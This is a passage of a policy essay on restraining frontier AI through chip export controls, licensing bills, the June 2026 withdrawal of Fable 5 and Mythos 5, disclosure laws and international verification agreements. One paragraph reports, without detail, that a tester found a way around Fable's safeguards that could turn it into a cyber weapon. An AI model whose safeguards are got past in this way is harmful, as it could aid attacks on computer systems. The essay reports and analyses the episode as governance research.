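Chip sellers have strong reasons to oppose the controls. Nvidia expected the April 2025 restriction on the H20 to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, campaigned against the policy, arguing that it would give the Chinese market to Huawei. He met President Trump shortly before the government reversed the restriction in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and in December Trump announced a 25% share for the H200. These arrangements put the government in much the same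 position as a patent owner that licenses its invention for a royalty.

Huang's argument could still be right despite Nvidia's interest. Sastry and colleagues report the worry that controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and the reply that China was already trying to do so before 2022. Both can be true, because a Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use an inferior substitute, whatever its government wants.

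The substitutes are Huawei's Ascend processors. In May 2025 BIS warned that using them anywhere in the world risked breaking US rules, because Huawei may have relied on American technology to make them. The warning can deter a company in Germany or Brazil, but it can hardly deter one in China. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to run on Ascend chips, and Z.AI is also working with Huawei.

It is uncertain whether these chips are good enough for frontier training. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western ones. He added that Chinese manufacturers still struggle to supply enough computing capacity, and that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution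 expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later.

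## Government licensing of developers and agreements between states

Unlike chip controls, which apply to a developer's suppliers, a government licensing requirement applies to the developer itself. The developer may not train or release a model until a government agency gives permission.

A government licence differs from a private one in who grants it, on what test and with what penalty. A patent owner can refuse permission for any reason, but the developer needs that permission only if it uses the patented method. An agency has to apply a test set by law, such as whether a medicine is safe, and the developer needs its permission whatever method it uses. The developer also can't legally pay the agency to drop its objections. Patent infringement isn't a crime in the United States, and the infringer usually has to pay damages. Breaking US export control law, which the government used in 2026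 in place of an AI licensing law, can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison.

A licence requirement avoids the weakness of most patents, which is that the developer can change its method or pay to carry on. But the licensing agency still has to know about the model and be willing to refuse a licence, and it has power only over companies within its jurisdiction.

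### From a 2023 paper to three bills

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers can't reliably make a released model safe, and that models spread quickly. They therefore proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a regulator to enforce both, possibly by requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model or even to train one.

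OpenAI was publicly asking for licensing at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how politics then turned against licensing and lawmakers settled on a milder rule requiring developers to publish their own safety frameworks. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

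In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have required federal testing of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its release. Only Congress could have changed that threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer operations. If that is right, the bill would not have covered them.

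By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which has become law. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and, for the original FRONTIER Act, on WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

| Bill | What triggers review | Who decides | What the government may block |
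|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026, since revised) | Audits according to the developer's revenue and resources; in the July text, a block required an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary, with independent organisations doing the assessments | Development or release |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | The planned release of an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, also relying on independent organisations | Release |
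| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Use of a frontier model inside the company or outside it | Commerce Secretary, after tests by government evaluators who work inside the company | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

The bills differ most in whether a developer can proceed if the regulator does nothing. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer go ahead unless the government stops it, while the MONITOR Act makes it wait for approval. Only the MONITOR Act therefore creates a licence in the strict sense.

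Unlike the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act covers a developer's use of its own unreleased models, which developers use to help build the next ones. The draft would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a related restriction, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to work on its successor. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

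The bills' prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and the three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act.

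### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government acquired something close to a licensing power in June 2026 without a new statute, though developers take part voluntarily. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) points out that the order imposes no licensing requirement, and the order's text expressly disclaims one.

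Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible for controlling a model's weights but doubtful for controlling ordinary use, because someone who types a question into a website receives no weights. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented.

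The government said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. No court decided who was right, because the parties settled the matter. A second letter on 26 June restored access for some trusted partners, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations.

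Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner (2026) treats these steps as licensing in practice in an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licensing regime, but the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

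This is a convincing account of the developers' incentives. A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models in one evening will probably wait for approval, whatever the executive order says. But the system lacks most of what makes a licence predictable. The administration finished its framework in August and refused to publish it, so a developer cannot read the test it has to pass. Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

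The June order is strong evidence that some rules can restrain developers despite the profit they expect. Anthropic, a leading developer, gave up its best models within hours, against its will. A patent owner would need years to get a court ruling, and the judge could order payment instead. But the June order lasted only 19 days, and it restricted the use of two finished models, not the training of new ones. The government wanted better safeguards against hacking and had no evident wish to slow Anthropic down.

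### Laws that require disclosure

State and European laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first among the states. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents.

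None of these laws requires permission to train or release a model. A developer that files its reports on time can release any model, although the Commission can order it off the European market afterwards. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026.

Disclosure still helps make licensing possible, because a regulator can't judge a model it knows nothing about. It also creates a record that regulators can use to hold a developer to its promises. That may explain why state laws have been so contentious in Congress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state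 laws.

### Objections to licensing

Established developers might use licensing to keep out competitors, because they can afford the lawyers and can help write the licensing test. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would allow a halt only if a federal judge ordered it and a model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses the company of putting its business interests ahead of safety.

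The usual reply is that only frontier developers would need a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five of them, so a start-up could work for years without a licence, but a company trying to become the sixth would need one. Someone who wants fewer frontier models might not mind that barrier, but a regulator captured by the incumbents would presumably approve their models too.

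A regulator may also be slow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, is underfunded and has no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring tests before release binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, enough time for six new models at a rate of one every three months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Slowness would weaken the restraint under the FRONTIER Act, where an overworked regulator would let models through by default, but not under the MONITOR Act, where the default would hold them up.

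Political abuse is a more serious worry. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it ordered the withdrawal, and Conner imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model and denying it to the Democratic National Committee. The Atlantic Council's article proposes that such an order require a written finding of broad, continuing harm, sent to Congress within 48 hours, and expire after 30 days. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests secret. Export rules for encryption have worked this way for decades, with key length as the public threshold. A licence might also restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech but wants constitutional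 protections built in regardless.

These safeguards would make justified orders harder to issue, as well as politically motivated ones. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Zvi quotes, defends Anthropic on similar grounds. Anthropic's draft has weaker shutdown powers than the FRONTIER Act, but he argues that this could make sense to someone who takes safety seriously and distrusts the president.

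Finally, the work may move abroad. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that an American off switch would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 15 days after Fable 5 returned, and promised downloadable weights that no government could switch off. Licensing would probably not drive out the leading American developers, because customers can change models more easily than a frontier developer can move its staff, data centres and investors, and a licence law can also cover foreign companies that sell in the United States. But American licensing has no force over a Chinese developer working in China, which gives American officials a reason not to require licences at home.

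### When the state wants the technology

Licensing works only if the government is willing to refuse licences, and a government that wants AI for its own purposes may instead press developers to loosen their restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it had never before applied to an American firm, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified military systems the next day, Conner writes. Anthropic's private terms kept its models from those uses, but the military could still get a frontier model from OpenAI.

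A state in that position could still hold back if a rival did too. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, blames both the profit motive and a worldwide "collective action problem." Each company and country fears falling behind if it alone slows down. An agreement would need a shared interest in slowing down, limits that each side can check, and a response that deters violations.

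A simple model shows how the three fit together. Let R be the value to a state of an agreement that both sides keep, T the value of cheating without being caught, and P the value of being caught, after which the rival responds. If d is the chance that the rival detects the cheating in time, the state keeps the agreement when

R > (1 − d) × T + d × P

which, if T is greater than R and R is greater than P, means that d must exceed (T − R) ÷ (T − P). The table sets R at 60 and P at 20. All the values are invented.

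| Value of successful cheating, T | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | None |
| 70 | 20% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

In the top row, the state prefers the agreement even if it could cheat without being caught, perhaps because it fears losing control of the system it builds. As the gain from undetected cheating grows, inspections have to improve, although a harsher response can partly make up for weaker inspections. If T is 200 and being caught is worth −100 instead of 20, the state needs to expect only a 47% chance of detection to keep to the agreement.

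Several recent proposals are meant to supply these elements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, monitors any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips and restricts some research. *The Closing Window* considers a similar plan. Belfield's proposal gives states a reason to join, because those without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

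*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check such limits without exposing each other's secrets. It identifies six largely independent methods, which use security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still has to be built and tested.

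Governments can't rely on an international court to deal with a breach of an agreement, since a state can block even a WTO ruling by appealing it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to deter each other by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Such deterrence needs no treaty, but it requires good intelligence about a rival's progress, and a state that misread its rival could start a war.

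Public proposals from American politicians and AI company employees are more modest. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Senator Maria Cantwell wants common standards with allies and an emergency line to China modelled on the Cold War "red phone" (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Neither proposal would limit training runs, but both could make a later agreement easier to reach.

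Sceptics doubt all three elements. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and a government that believes this sees little to gain from mutual restraint. Amodei fears the technology but still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build it first. Distrust also makes inspection harder. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking functions in its chips, so they would be unlikely to welcome American monitoring devices in Chinese data centres.

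Better algorithms may be the greatest difficulty. If an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed, as assumed above, 16 of them would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so clusters below the monitoring limit look harmless today. But if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, in four years the same 16 chips could train a model that matches one of today's 10^26-operation models in about 140 days. The draft agreement restricts research for that reason, but inspectors would struggle to tell whether a mathematician in a government laboratory has thought of a better training method.

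### The record of technological restraint

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for both sides. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. But the treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. The treaty restrained states that did not yet have the technology far more than those that did.

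Rivals have also limited weapons they both had and valued. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and allowed inspectors on each other's territory. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. Such agreements depend heavily on whether each side can check the other's compliance. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other states could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

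The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. A training run would be easier to hide than a missile, and an AI agreement that relied on declarations alone would have the same weakness as the convention.

Among non-military agreements, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frontier developers have no comparable substitute to sell. Restraint on editing human embryos has mostly held as well, and no government thought this restraint would make it lose a war. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke it in 2018 and went to prison.

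It is hard to estimate a success rate from such cases because the sample is biased. Technologies that people abandoned early often never got a name, so historians overlook them and restraint looks rarer than it was. But lists of successful restraint tend to include technologies that nobody wanted very much, which makes restraint look easier than it is. Hidden breaches are discovered late, if at all. Russia admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1992, so an observer in 1980 could have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. Observers may also credit a treaty with restraint when states avoided a weapon only because it was expensive or useless.

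The nuclear cases are the most relevant because states had a strong incentive to have the weapons. They suggest that rivals can agree on limits they can check, usually after each has secured enough of the technology to feel safe. They offer much less support for an agreement to stop before anyone has it. Nuclear weapons also earn their owners no revenue, whereas a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars in ordinary business, so limits on AI would face lobbying from developers as well as generals.

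### Whether a strong incentive defeats every rule

Even if profits and national security can defeat a patent, they may not defeat a licence or a treaty as easily. Whether a rule holds depends on the size of the incentive to break it and on how the rule counters that incentive, which differs from one rule to another.

A developer can weigh the damages for infringing a patent against what it would gain, but the June order didn't let Anthropic pay a royalty and keep selling Fable 5. Anthropic had to comply regardless of the models' great commercial value, though that value gave both the company and the government a reason to settle quickly.

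A licence, like a patent, cannot restrain the state that grants it, because that state can waive it. An agreement between rival states is different because some of their incentives can support it. A government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power has equally strong reasons to build it and to stop its rival from building it. By accepting mutual limits, it gives up the first aim to achieve the second. That bargain can be attractive if neither side is confident of winning, and more so if both fear losing control of what they build.

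The objection is right about the extreme case. In the table, when the prize is large enough, deterrence requires almost certain detection, which no proposed method can offer. A state that expected a decisive and safe victory, and thought it could hide its work, would break any agreement. In less extreme cases, better inspection and a credible response can still change what a state does, even when the prize is large enough to make a patent irrelevant.
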